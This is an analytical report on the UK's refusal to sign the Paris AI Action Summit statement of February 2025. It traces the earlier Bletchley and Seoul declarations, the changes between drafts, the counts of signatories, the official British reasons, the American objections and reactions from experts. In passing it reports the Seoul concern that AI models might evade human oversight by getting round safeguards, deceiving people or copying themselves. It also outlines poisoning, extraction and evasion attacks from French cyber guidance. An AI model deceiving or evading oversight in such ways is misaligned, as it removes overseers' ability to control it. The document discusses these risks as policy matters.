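# The UK's refusal to sign the Paris AI Action Summit statement, February 2025

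## The Paris statement: its origins, its drafts and its signatories

The AI Action Summit, a two-day meeting of governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups in Paris, ended on 11 February 2025 with the publication of its short *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), or the Paris statement. Fifty-eight states endorsed it, including China and the summit's co-chairs, France and India, as did the European Union and the African Union Commission. The United Kingdom and the United States did not sign. The statement is not legally binding.

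Britain's absence from the list of signatories stood out because its government had started this series of summits, hosting the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023. It also co-chaired the second, in Seoul, in May 2024. Britain and the United States did not immediately explain why they had not signed, Business Recorder reported in *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration* (2025). A British spokesperson then said that the text was too vague on global governance and too weak on national security, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by CSIS, a Washington think tank. Judging that objection requires knowing what governments had promised each other before Paris.

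### What governments agreed at Bletchley and Seoul

The Bletchley summit was small and focused on safety. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed the text that the UK government published as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). Its most distinctive passages concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. The signatories warned that these models could be deliberately misused or could depart from human intentions. They were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and saw a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

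The Declaration's commitments were fairly modest. Governments would identify the risks they had in common and build a shared scientific understanding of them. Each would also develop its own risk-based policies, including more transparency from developers, better tests and more expertise inside government. The Declaration allowed national approaches to differ and set no deadlines. A smaller group of ten countries and the EU, without China or India, issued a separate statement with leading AI companies on working together. The UK government published it as *Safety Testing* (2023).

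At the AI Seoul Summit, ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a more specific statement, reproduced in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). It describes two kinds of severe risk: a model might give real help to non-state groups seeking chemical or biological weapons, or it might evade human oversight by getting round safeguards, deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The ministers planned to identify the thresholds at which such risks would become severe if nobody took measures against them. Their "ambition" was to have proposals ready for consideration before the French summit. China attended but did not sign, as the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* shows.

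Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and China's Zhipu.ai, made a parallel promise to publish safety frameworks before the Paris meeting, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*. Each framework was to define the level of risk the company would consider intolerable. The companies also agreed not to develop or deploy any model they could not keep below that level.

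At Seoul, the leaders of ten countries and the EU, including the British prime minister, also widened the subject by signing a declaration that put innovation and inclusivity alongside safety. They endorsed "socio-cultural, linguistic, and gender diversity" and environmentally sustainable AI, according to the Australian government's copy of the text. The Bletchley Declaration mentions the digital divide and the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. Britain had therefore already signed texts containing much the same language as the words "inclusive" and "sustainable" in the title of the Paris statement.

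### The design of the Paris summit

France went much further. Its plan, circulated in the Council of the EU's *AOB for the meeting of the Transport, Telecommunications and Energy Council* (2024), divided the summit into public interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust, and global governance. Safety came under trust instead of having its own track. The French government listed risks including misinformation, discrimination, malicious use and a wider digital divide, but not loss of human control over AI. Anne Bouverot, President Macron's special envoy for the summit, had dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction", according to *Leaked*, the article in which the news site Transformer published a draft of the statement.

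The British had capped Bletchley at 100 people from 30 countries, while CSIS counted more than 1,000 participants from more than 100 countries in Paris. The *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* records that the organisers involved over 700 stakeholders in five working groups. France wanted three main results: a platform to help countries build up their AI capacity, progress on sustainable AI, and a clearer and more inclusive system of global governance. CSIS thought the size of the gathering made consensus much harder to reach. The size probably also pushed the text towards subjects on which there was little disagreement.

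### What the statement contains

The signatories affirmed six priorities:

- wider access to AI, to reduce digital divides
- AI that is "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy"
- innovation without excessive market concentration
- good effects on work and labour markets
- sustainability for people and the planet
- international cooperation on governance

The most concrete item is a Public Interest AI Platform and Incubator, intended to support shared work on data, models, computing power, auditing, training and finance. A footnote in the AI Action Summit's original release names nine founding members: Chile, Finland, France, Germany, India, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria and Slovenia. Most signatories were not founders, and signing did not oblige a country to join. Italy voted for the EU's endorsement but reserved its position on the platform because too few details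 were available, according to the Council of the EU's *End of written procedure* (2025).

The signatories noted that a summit had discussed energy for the first time and welcomed an observatory run with the International Energy Agency. The agency's head announced that the observatory would open on 10 April, according to Climate Action's *Leaders from government business and international organisations*. The signatories also supported a network of observatories to study how AI affects employment, training and working conditions. They set no targets for energy use or employment.

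The governance paragraph bears most directly on the first British complaint. It calls for "global reflection" on a long list of questions, from safety and humanitarian law to gender equality and intellectual property. The participants then reaffirmed their commitment to start two UN processes, a Global Dialogue on AI governance and an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Both came from the Global Digital Compact, which the UN General Assembly had already adopted. The charge of vagueness is easy to understand here, because the paragraph does not assign tasks to particular bodies or explain how the UN's work would fit with that of the OECD, the G7 or the earlier summits, beyond a general wish to avoid duplication.

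The statement covers safety in one paragraph of three sentences. In the first, the signatories describe trust and safety as a condition for enjoying AI's benefits. In the second, they commend the Bletchley and Seoul summits and "note" the voluntary commitments made there. In the third, they undertake to keep addressing risks to information integrity and to continue work on transparency. The word "risks" appears nowhere else in the statement. It contains nothing on frontier AI, biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control or government testing of models, all of which Britain and its partners had put into the earlier texts.

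A footnote restricts the statement to civil uses of AI, "in line with the approach of previous Summits". This restriction is a poor explanation for the statement's silence on security. The ministers in Seoul had confined their work on frontier models to those "commercially or publicly available" and still discussed weapons, because a civilian model can help someone build one. The footnote excluded military uses, but the drafters could still have addressed terrorists, criminals or uncontrolled models.

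The statement also omits the thresholds promised in Seoul. The signatories neither presented proposals nor set a new date for them, a gap that Transformer had pointed out before the summit. Officials may still have worked on proposals that never reached the leaders' text. CSIS found that many of the companies did meet their commitments, although none presented its framework at the summit. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies with published policies, including ten of the original sixteen. It does not list IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute or Zhipu.ai. Britain was still interested in the scheme, and on 7 February, four days before the refusal, officials added further organisations to the UK government's page for the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI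 Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

### How the text changed before the summit

Three versions of the statement are nearly identical: the 30 January draft that Transformer published, the 7 February text in the Council of the EU's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), and the final release of 11 February.

| Passage | 30 January | 7 February | 11 February |
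|---|---|---|---|
| Countries taking part | "XX" | "XX" | "over 100" |
| Work on AI governance | "We take notes of efforts and discussions" in international forums | "We have worked towards a mapping of existing areas of AI governance" | Same as 30 January |
| Limit to civil uses | Not in the published copy | Footnote | Footnote |
| Founders of the platform | Not named | Not named | Nine named in a footnote |
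| World Summit on the Information Society | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Footnote |
| Safety paragraph | Same | Same | Same |

The footnote missing from the January draft may mean little. Transformer's copy could have lost it when the text was reproduced, since the copy of the final statement on the Canadian prime minister's website also lacks the footnotes. The only clear difference is one sentence in the body of the text.

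The sentence on mapping most likely refers to the work of a governance working group, which its co-chairs, Singh and Verdier, described in *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*. Over seven months, 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society groups tried to map the field and find its gaps and overlaps. They also compiled a review of existing initiatives, based on what the organisations reported about themselves. The rapporteurs decided not to publish it because they had neither the capacity nor the legitimacy to check those reports. Without a published review, the sentence on mapping had less to refer to, though nobody has given that as the reason for its absence.

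Oddly, the mapping sentence replaced the wording of 30 January in the 7 February version, but the earlier wording later returned. The hosts may have tried a change and dropped it, or the EU may have been working from a separate or older draft. The second explanation is plausible because the EU had its own procedure. Member states discussed drafts on 14, 21 and 31 January and received a "final version" on 4 February, according to the Council of the EU's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025). The document of 7 February differs from that version only by a small change to the title. Governments completed their approval on the evening of 6 February. They therefore approved a text with the mapping sentence, but the EU's name then appeared under one without it.

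Larger cuts came earlier. In an early draft seen by Frank Hersey of the regulatory news service MLex, the signatories promised "clear monitoring" of progress on the Bletchley and Seoul commitments (Hersey, 2025, *Paris, where the world left AI safety and regulation concerns behind*). By 30 January they merely noted those commitments. A reference to the work of the international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, was also gone. *Expectations for Paris AI summit agreement further reduced, draft documents show* (Hersey, 2025) reports that draft EU documents also showed a retreat on human rights, job protection, the environment and governance. Any bargaining that shaped the safety paragraph seems to have happened before the leak.

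After that the text hardly changed, although governments were still sending comments. The register entry for the Austrian Parliament's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) shows that Austria filed some on 31 January. Britain is unlikely to have refused to sign because of a late change of wording, since the passages its government found inadequate had been in the draft for at least twelve days.

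This does not mean that Britain had accepted them or failed to object. A text can stay the same because nobody asked for changes or because the hosts rejected every request. The full drafts from earlier in January, which might show British proposals on security or testing, are not public. Without those drafts, it is unclear whether Britain fought for a stronger safety paragraph and lost, or made little effort to get one.

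### Who signed

The final list, published by the AI Action Summit (2025), has 60 signatories: 58 states, the European Union and the African Union Commission. The states include all 27 EU members. News reports give other totals, and much of the confusion comes from the first list, which the French presidency released on 11 February. It had 58 entries for states, but Estonia appeared twice and Cambodia was missing, so it named only 57. It also included the UN, the OECD and other international bodies, as well as private and academic organisations such as the AI company Hugging Face and the university Sciences Po, for a total of 73 lines.

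The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) reports that 58 countries signed. CSIS counts 61 "countries and regional blocs", Climate Action counts 63 signatories, 61 of them countries, and HRD's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* counts 64. Some of these numbers may depend on where a reader stopped counting, since the European Commission is on line 61 of the first list and the Council of Europe is on line 64. Business Recorder reported the presidency as saying that more countries could still sign, so the total may have changed during the day. Climate Action's figure of 61 countries matches neither list.

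Of the 28 countries in the Bletchley Declaration, 22 signed in Paris. The six that did not were Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye, the United Kingdom and the United States. The same six are the only countries that signed the ministers' statement in Seoul but are missing from the Paris list. Dozens of the countries represented in Paris did not sign, and a country may be missing from the list because its government stayed away, failed to get approval in time or had no strong view, rather than because it refused. The evidence of refusal is better for Britain, whose government confirmed and defended its decision not to sign.

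Britain's decision was unusual among the ten countries that had signed the leaders' declaration in Seoul, which committed them to closer cooperation on AI safety science. Eight of them, including Canada, Japan, South Korea and Australia, also signed in Paris, though they had much the same reasons as Britain to find the safety paragraph thin.

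## The reasons Britain gave and the question of American influence

The British government's explanation for its refusal became more specific over three days. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, represented Britain in Paris because the prime minister, Keir Starmer, did not attend. On Monday 10 February, after American objections to the Paris statement had become public, Kyle told Politico that Britain was still "in negotiations" and was "engaging fully with the French". He also called the United States an "unignorable force", according to City AM's *UK and US refuse to sign AI summit agreement*.

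By early afternoon on Tuesday, reports from the summit indicated that neither Britain nor the United States would sign. No 10, the prime minister's office, declined to comment on "live" discussions, according to LBC's *UK appears not to have signed leaders’ declaration at AI summit* (2025). The prime minister's spokesman offered only the general rule that Britain signs initiatives that are in its national interest. He added that the government had "worked with the French throughout this process", according to The Independent's *UK and US have refused to sign ‘inclusive’ AI declaration at summit*. No 10 told journalists that it was "not aware of the US reasons or position", City AM reported. In an early BBC story excerpted in OODA Loop's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, No 10 said that Britain had not been able to agree every part of the text, but did not say which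 parts.

The government gave fuller reasons later that afternoon. It said the statement lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not do enough to address "harder questions" about national security, according to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025). The spokesman also said the statement did not reflect British policy on "opportunity and security", and insisted, "This isn't about the US." BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* reports that the government nevertheless "agreed with much of" the text. A minister was less specific, citing "areas within the agreement that we didn't quite agree with", according to MLex's *UK just ‘didn't agree' with parts of AI summit declaration, minister says*.

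LBC's *Refusal to sign AI declaration* (2025) reports that Sky News asked Alex Norris, the communities minister, on Wednesday morning whether Britain had sided with the new American administration. "No," he replied, "that's not how we make decisions." He said the government had done what was best for the British people, but gave no further detail about the text.

### How well the reasons fit the text

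Britain's complaint that the statement lacked "practical clarity" on global governance is accurate, but Britain had signed general statements before, including the Bletchley Declaration. Vague texts also tend to be easier to sign, because they commit a government to less. The objection would make more sense if British officials disliked the governance paragraph's move towards two new UN processes. "Practical clarity" might have been a polite way to express that dislike, but no British official said it was.

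The national security objection is more convincing. A government that cared about the Bletchley agenda had good reason to be disappointed by the statement's thin paragraph on safety. But disappointment does not clearly explain the refusal to sign. Britain could have signed a weak text and pursued security elsewhere, as the signatories were free to do. The text even included a sentence praising Britain's own summit.

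A government might still refuse to sign on principle, to show that it would not let summits it had founded drop the subject. Such a protest works only if it says clearly what is missing. No 10 did not give a public reason until the afternoon, and its one-sentence explanation gave no example of a risk the signatories should have named.

"Opportunity" is the least explained of the reasons. The statement makes innovation one of its six priorities. A government focused on growth might have disliked its aim of avoiding market concentration, its emphasis on sustainability, or the passage on "focusing on open AI models" in the copy published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025). The UK government did not cite any of these.

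No 10's claim not to know the American position is hard to accept at face value. On Monday Axios' *Paris AI summit forecast* had reported, citing unnamed sources, that the United States was unlikely to sign the current draft, and Kyle had told Politico that Britain "absolutely" engaged with the Americans. Perhaps the spokesman meant only that Washington had not formally given its reasons, which was true, as Reuters reported that day. Either way, the remark is poor evidence that Britain decided without regard to the United States.

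### The texts Britain did support

In the afternoon statement, No 10 pointed to agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity that Britain had signed at the summit. The full quotation appears in Storyfa's *UK and US snub France by refusing to sign AI summit declaration*, a copy of a Times report.

The sustainability agreement is almost certainly the Coalition for Sustainable AI, which France launched with the UN Environment Programme and the UN's International Telecommunication Union. The French Ministry of Ecological Transition's *New Coalition aims to put Artificial Intelligence on a more sustainable path* (2025) lists ten governments as supporters, including Britain but not the United States. The ministry updated that page on 21 February, so it does not by itself prove that Britain had joined by 11 February, the day of the refusal. However, the Norwegian Ministry of Digitalisation and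 Public Governance's *Norway joins international coalition for sustainable AI* (2025), dated 11 February, names the United Kingdom as a participant. Britain is still among the 14 governments listed on the Coalition for Sustainable AI's *Members & Supporters* page.

On the same day it refused to sign the statement, Britain joined a coalition that aims, among other things, to make sure that future AI summits deal with sustainability, according to the Norwegian Ministry of Digitalisation and Public Governance. Britain is unlikely to have joined if it objected to the subject, so its membership counts heavily against the idea that it refused to sign because of the word "sustainable".

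The cybersecurity agreement is probably ANSSI's *Building trust in AI through a cyber risk-based approach* (2025), a risk analysis by the French national cybersecurity agency. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre co-signed it with 18 other agencies, none of them American. The analysis sorts attacks specific to AI into three kinds:

- poisoning, in which an attacker alters training data or a model's parameters to change its responses
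- extraction, in which an attacker recovers confidential data from the system
- evasion, in which an attacker alters the inputs so that the system does not work as intended

It also covers attacks through suppliers and through other software connected to an AI system. The agencies advise organisations to map their supply chains, limit those connections and keep a human check on critical actions. They ask governments to encourage cooperation between cybersecurity agencies and AI safety institutes.

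This document only partly addresses the British complaint about security, because it is about protecting AI systems from attackers. The agencies note that AI already lowers the skill needed for some cyberattacks, but they exclude AI-enhanced attacks from their analysis and do not discuss biological weapons or loss of control. ANSSI published the document on 7 February, four days before the refusal. It shows that British officials were content to work with France on AI security without the Americans. Because it is technical guidance from agencies, it is weaker evidence of how ministers would treat a leaders' declaration under press scrutiny.

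The newsletter article *World Powers Move to Lighten AI Regulation* reports that Britain and the United States signed none of the three statements issued at the summit: the main one, one on work, and one on military AI that 26 countries accepted. This does not contradict No 10, because neither the coalition nor the cybersecurity analysis is among the three.

| Text | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
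| Paris statement | Did not sign | Did not sign |
| Coalition for Sustainable AI | Supporter | Not listed |
| Cybersecurity risk analysis | Co-signed by its cyber agency | No agency listed |
| Statement on work | Did not sign, according to the newsletter | Did not sign, according to the newsletter |
| Statement on military AI | Did not sign, according to the newsletter | Did not sign, according to the newsletter |

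The last two rows may be unreliable, because the newsletter's description of the Paris statement, as calling on each country to enact policies, goes further than the statement's wording. If its descriptions of the other two texts are accurate, Britain's refusal was part of a slightly wider pattern, and No 10 cited the two examples that favoured its case.

### Vance's speech and the American objections

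JD Vance, the American vice-president, arrived at the Grand Palais shortly before 10 am on Tuesday and heard speeches by Macron and the Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi (Sanger, *Vice Presidential Pool Reports of February 11, 2025*, 2025). Vance then spoke for about 15 minutes, well before No 10 gave its reasons for not signing. He said he had not come to discuss AI safety, "which was the title of the conference a couple of years ago", but AI opportunity (Roll Call, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, 2025).

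Vance made four main points. He said American AI would remain the "gold standard" and the United States wanted to be other countries' partner of choice. He warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. He argued that AI had to stay free of ideological bias and must not become a tool of censorship. He also said the administration would pursue a "pro-worker growth path", in which AI made workers more productive instead of replacing them.

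Vance was suspicious of safety rules partly because, he argued, large established companies often wanted regulation. He said governments should ask whether it served the public or those companies. He thought the countries that built power plants and chip factories would lead in AI, and he dismissed "hand-wringing about safety".

In the sharpest passages of his speech, Vance attacked two EU laws: the Digital Services Act, for its rules on removing content and policing misinformation, and the General Data Protection Regulation, for the costs it imposes on smaller firms. He said that America "cannot and will not accept" foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology companies. His criticism could also apply to Britain, which was beginning to enforce the Online Safety Act, a law on harmful online content. Tasioulas, Cofone and Green, in *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global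 AI governance*, think Vance was probably referring to that act as well as to the EU laws.

Vance also warned against working with authoritarian regimes, which he accused of stealing AI and using it for surveillance, military intelligence and propaganda. He did not name China, which signed the Paris statement that day, but he mentioned subsidised CCTV and 5G equipment and said that partnering with such regimes meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master".

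None of Vance's four points is an objection to a particular passage in the Paris statement, and two of his themes overlap with it. As Tasioulas and colleagues observe, the signatories also wanted AI to benefit workers and wanted to prevent market concentration. For the specific American objections, the evidence is press reporting and commentary:

- Axios reported on Monday that the Biden administration had contributed to the draft and that its successor wanted to go in new directions.
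- The Times, in the copy on Storyfa, reported that the Americans had pushed for the removal of language such as "inclusive" and "sustainable".
- An earlier Times report is cited in RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary by the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh. According to that report, the Americans wanted no mention of existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the United Nations.
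- CSIS lists reported objections to multilateralism, inclusivity, diversity and environmental challenges.

Except on existential risk, these accounts agree fairly well with one another and with the final text, in which the UN and the environment are prominent. The draft of 30 January already omitted existential risk, so the Americans could not have removed it at the summit.

The reported American objections have little in common with the British ones. Britain said it wanted more on security threats. The Americans reportedly wanted less on the UN, diversity and the environment, and no mention of the gravest risk. Both governments may have disliked the governance paragraph, though Britain called it unclear and the Americans apparently found it too multilateral.

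### Competing explanations

CSIS concludes that Britain and the United States declined to sign for "very different reasons". That accurately describes what each side was reported to want, but it is weaker as an account of Britain's motives. CSIS takes the British reason from a spokesperson's remarks to the Financial Times, so its analysis cannot independently confirm that No 10 was being candid.

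Many observers thought that Britain was following Washington. The Times wrote that Downing Street "appears to have sided with Washington", and Tasioulas and colleagues, of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, see "a strategic alignment with the US" as one of two causes. Britain had a plausible motive, because President Trump had just decided on steel and aluminium tariffs that would affect it. The BBC understood that the government would not immediately retaliate, as it tried to stay on good terms with Washington while moving closer to the EU. Refusing to sign a non-binding statement would have been an easy way to help relations with Washington.

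Other British choices that week suggest the government was not determined to please the Americans. The Times reported that on Monday Kyle pledged not to soften the online safety rules to appease Washington, and said that mandatory testing of AI models would go ahead and involve American companies. Britain also supported two French-led texts without the United States. These choices rule out wholesale alignment but not a small concession. A government that meant to hold firm on its laws might have been especially glad to make a gesture that did not require it to give up any legislation.

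In *The UK in the AI regulation debate*, Critch and Luke argue that the refusal followed from the Labour government's search for economic growth, which had led it towards light regulation before Trump returned to the White House. Kyle had commissioned the AI Opportunities Action Plan in the government's first months, and it appeared in January. The government was therefore already using the word "opportunities" before Vance made opportunity the theme of his speech, so No 10's use of the word a few hours after he spoke does not show that it was following him.

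Critch and Luke's argument explains the general direction of British policy better than it explains this decision. They describe the Paris statement as a call for regulation that committed its signatories to act, but it created no legal duties and required no new rules, so a government could sign it and regulate as lightly as before. France, the host, was itself using the summit to attract investment. A growth policy that was already in place also does not explain why Britain was still negotiating on Monday. Critch and Luke deny only that American pressure was the sole reason, which leaves room for another cause. Tasioulas and colleagues name an existing preference for lighter regulation than the EU's as a second cause, so the two accounts differ mainly in how much weight they give to American influence.

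Britain may have genuinely objected to the statement's weak language on security. This would be consistent with the statement's contents and Britain's earlier role, and it could explain the late negotiation if Kyle was still asking for changes that France would not make. But it does not explain why several close partners with similar interests signed anyway. Something must have made refusal more attractive to Britain than to Canada or Japan, possibly its growth policy, its wish for good relations with Trump, or both.

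The timing does not show whether Britain followed the United States or decided independently. The American position became public before Britain announced its own, as one would expect if Britain was following. But the safety paragraph had not changed since 30 January, so British officials had plenty of time to reach their own view and might have announced it on the last day whatever the Americans did. During the short gap between No 10's refusal to comment and its list of reasons, officials may have been looking for a justification or waiting until the decision was final.

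The denials prove even less, because a government would deny following Washington whether or not it had done so. Norris's answer adds little to No 10's, since he was a communities minister repeating a collective position and said the government would "speak as one voice". The denials also don't address a milder kind of influence. Once the United States had decided not to sign, Britain could refuse without being the only prominent absentee, while signing would have placed it with the EU and China against its closest ally. Ministers could have weighed this without any request from Washington and still sincerely said that they acted in the national interest.

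A record of what Kyle asked the French to change on Monday would be better evidence. A request for language on weapons or model testing would support the official account. If he had asked to cut the passages on the UN or inclusivity, the British position would look much closer to the American one.

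## Reactions from researchers, campaigners, industry and Parliament

Safety researchers were among the harshest critics of the Paris statement, and some were glad Britain did not sign it. Most critics of the refusal worked on other subjects, such as misinformation, data or technology ethics, and some of them liked the statement.

### Criticism of the text

Critics attacked the draft statement before the summit began. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, told Transformer that the leaked text was "wholly devoid of any action to address AI risk". Miotti objected mainly that it ignored the danger from superintelligent systems. Another expert, speaking anonymously, wanted governments to say that they would prepare for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work, within a few years.

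Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, called the failure to address catastrophic risks "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude", according to Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit*. He remained critical of the text after attending the summit. He called its only plan for achieving safety, an open and inclusive process, "completely meaningless", as Carroll (2025) reported in *Why the UK didn't sign up to global AI agreement*.

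Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, said the text did not build on earlier safety commitments and offered no tools for holding technology companies accountable for harms, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit*. But she saw promise in the sustainability coalition and the new foundation for public interest AI. Nick Moës of The Future Society, a non-profit, told Transformer that the energy observatory was an "important step forward", though he wanted stronger international efforts against systemic risks.

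Marcus's institute had already published its criticism on Monday 10 February, according to UKTN's *Paris AI summit declaration ‘not strong enough’ says Lovelace Institute* (2025), so it was not reacting to Britain's decision. The same article cites a Politico report from that day, in which unnamed sources said Britain would not sign. If they were right, the government was at least leaning towards refusal before Vance spoke on Tuesday.

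Several prominent AI figures also commented on the summit, but their remarks are poor evidence of their views on Britain's refusal to sign. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity" in a company statement. He wanted the next one to focus on keeping democracies ahead in AI, on security risks and on economic disruption. His worries about weapons and autonomous systems resemble the "harder questions" that No 10 said the Paris statement had neglected, but he did not mention that statement or the countries that refused to sign it.

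Yoshua Bengio, who led the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review that grew out of the Bletchley summit, believed that leaders had missed an opportunity to take AI's risks seriously. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was more polite and spoke of "really useful discussions". The AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes both men in the newsletter article *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit*, but neither quotation mentions Britain.

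### Disagreement among safety advocates about the refusal

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, urged countries not to sign because it found the text extremely vague and unambitious, according to CSIS. A Deccan Herald columnist quoted Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who co-founded the institute, as calling ambiguous pledges "a step backwards for international and technical collaboration". The columnist found Britain's explanation "more sensible" than the American position.

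People who hear only that a country refused to sign a weak safety text may conclude that it opposes safety. Tegmark seems to have seen something like this happen. Davies reported in *There is a global consensus for AI safety despite Paris Summit backlash* that Tegmark said three months later that Paris had "left a misimpression that people don't agree about AI safety". Tegmark was promoting an agreement on research priorities that experts had reached in Singapore, and he did not blame Britain. But the refusals by Britain and the United States were the most visible disagreement at the summit.

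Herbie Bradley, formerly of the UK AI Safety Institute, also criticised the draft, telling Transformer that it contained nothing concrete about technical research or government testing of AI systems. He thought that signing a text like the draft would not be in the new US administration's interest, "and if so then the UK should strongly consider also declining to sign". He did not explain why Britain should follow. One possible reason is that British testers need to work with American companies and officials, and a quarrel over a weak document could harm more useful work. On that view, Britain could have followed the US and still protected the Bletchley agenda.

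Safety advocates disagreed about how much the motive for refusing mattered. Daniel Eth, whose posts Mowshowitz quotes, was "proud of the US & UK for not signing on", because the text ignored loss of control and the risk of biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. Mowshowitz thought the text was worse than no statement at all and accepted No 10's explanation as "the right reason to refuse". He criticised the Americans much more harshly because he believed they had helped remove the discussion of risk and then refused to sign because of the language on diversity.

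Others in the same article were less trusting. Connor Axiotes was unsure how happy to be, because safety did not seem to be the reason Britain and the United States had refused to sign. The researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh joked that Britain had fallen back on "its only coherent policy position" of not annoying the Americans. When he heard that Kyle still intended to make companies submit their models for testing, he took back "every mean thing" he had said about Britain. In his longer commentary on the summit for RUSI, he quoted the British explanation without questioning it.

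These advocates had similar opinions of the text, so their approval is weak evidence of why Britain refused. Eth and Mowshowitz could welcome the refusal whatever the reason for it. Axiotes and Ó hÉigeartaigh, like most outsiders, were inferring a motive from that week's politics.

### Critics and supporters outside the safety community

The best-known criticism of the refusal came from Andrew Dudfield, head of AI at the fact-checking charity Full Fact, who said that the government "risks undercutting its hard-won credibility" as a leader in trustworthy AI. In Full Fact's press release, *UK's failure to sign AI Action statement undermines credibility* (2025), he also asked for bolder action at home against AI-generated misinformation. Dudfield had more reason than Miotti to value the text, because the only risk the Paris signatories named was to information integrity, Full Fact's own subject.

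The law firm Pinsent Masons similarly worried that people might see the refusal as damaging Britain's leading role in AI collaboration. This prediction is plausible, but neither Full Fact nor Pinsent Masons pointed to a government or company that had lost confidence in Britain. Adam Leon Smith of BCS, the professional body for computing, told Computer Weekly that 88% of technology experts surveyed wanted Britain to take a lead on ethical standards. He added that this could happen "through a declaration or not", so the survey does not show that experts wanted the government to sign.

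Other critics mainly objected that they could not tell what the government disliked in the statement. Michael Birtwistle, an associate director at the Ada Lovelace Institute, told the BBC that the disagreement was "difficult to pinpoint". This is compatible with Marcus's criticism of the text, because she found different faults from the ones the government described. Jeni Tennison, who runs the non-profit Connected by Data, said it was unclear whether Britain objected to any particular part or was "simply trying to stay on the good side of Trump and US investors".

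Damian Collins, a former technology minister who had left Parliament in 2024, wrote in The New World's *What happened at the AI summit in Paris?* that the refusal looked like an attempt to show sympathy for Trump's deregulation "without actually showing a way forward". He thought Britain could have been a balancing force between the United States and the EU, and feared that it would now be "adrift".

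Tasioulas and colleagues, the Oxford ethicists, took nearly the opposite position to the Future of Life Institute. They welcomed the text because it shifted from existential threats to human rights, sustainability and work. They also thought the British and American refusals might matter more than anything in it. Mike Bracken, of the consultancy Public Digital, thought both sides made too much of the document. He told Computer Weekly that the money and institutions announced in Paris were "far more important than the communique".

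The clearest business support came from UKAI, a trade body for British AI companies, whose chief executive, Tim Flagg, told the BBC that it "cautiously welcomes" the refusal. He doubted that environmental responsibility would be easy to balance against the industry's growing need for energy, and he wanted to keep opportunities to work with American partners. UKAI's position does little to support the official account, because the government had given neither reason. It had joined the sustainability coalition and denied following Washington. Another trade body, techUK, recorded the refusal without judging it in *What were the outcomes of the Paris AI Action Summit?*, so there is no good basis for saying that British industry as a whole was pleased.

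### Was Britain defending Bletchley?

Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet offered the most favourable interpretation of Britain's refusal in RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*. They considered the summit a setback for managing AI risk and looked for signs that the work might continue elsewhere. Britain had refused to sign, citing vagueness and security, but continued to fund the AI Security Institute and work at the research agency ARIA. Campos and Touzet argued that these facts together "can be interpreted as willingness to defend the Bletchley legacy" and to use British expertise in safety as a competitive advantage. They hoped that Britain and the EU might form a bloc on risk management.

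Some official remarks fit this interpretation. LBC reported that a No 10 spokesman, asked whether the government was worried about upsetting France, said no and added that Britain had always been clear about the need "to ensure safety is baked into AI from the outset". Ó hÉigeartaigh noted for RUSI that Kyle had said losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic".

But if the government had refused in order to defend Bletchley, it would probably have said so. When No 10 explained the refusal, it did not mention the Bletchley Declaration, frontier model testing or the risk thresholds that governments had promised in Seoul. The spokesman gave "opportunity" as much emphasis as security, but wanting more opportunity does not defend a programme about grave risks. Campos and Touzet also described the British objection as being about "national safety", while the government spoke of national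 security. A minister can worry about terrorists and hostile states without caring much about accidents or uncontrolled models, which were also part of the Bletchley agenda.

Continued spending on the institute is good evidence that Britain still valued work on AI risk, but weaker evidence of why it refused to sign, because it could have signed and kept the institute. And the proposed partners in the risk bloc, the EU and all its members, had endorsed the statement. Campos and Touzet may have been right about how Britain could use its refusal, but little in the public record suggests that Britain planned to use it that way.

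### The questions in Parliament

Over the next five months, members of both Houses of Parliament asked ministers to explain the refusal. On 12 February, the day after it, a member submitted a written question asking what the government made of the Paris statement and whether it would suggest amendments. Lord Vallance, a technology minister, replied on 26 February. His answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (Vallance, 2025), repeated No 10's complaints about global governance and national security almost word for word. He said Britain had worked "incredibly closely" with the French, but he did not address the question about amendments.

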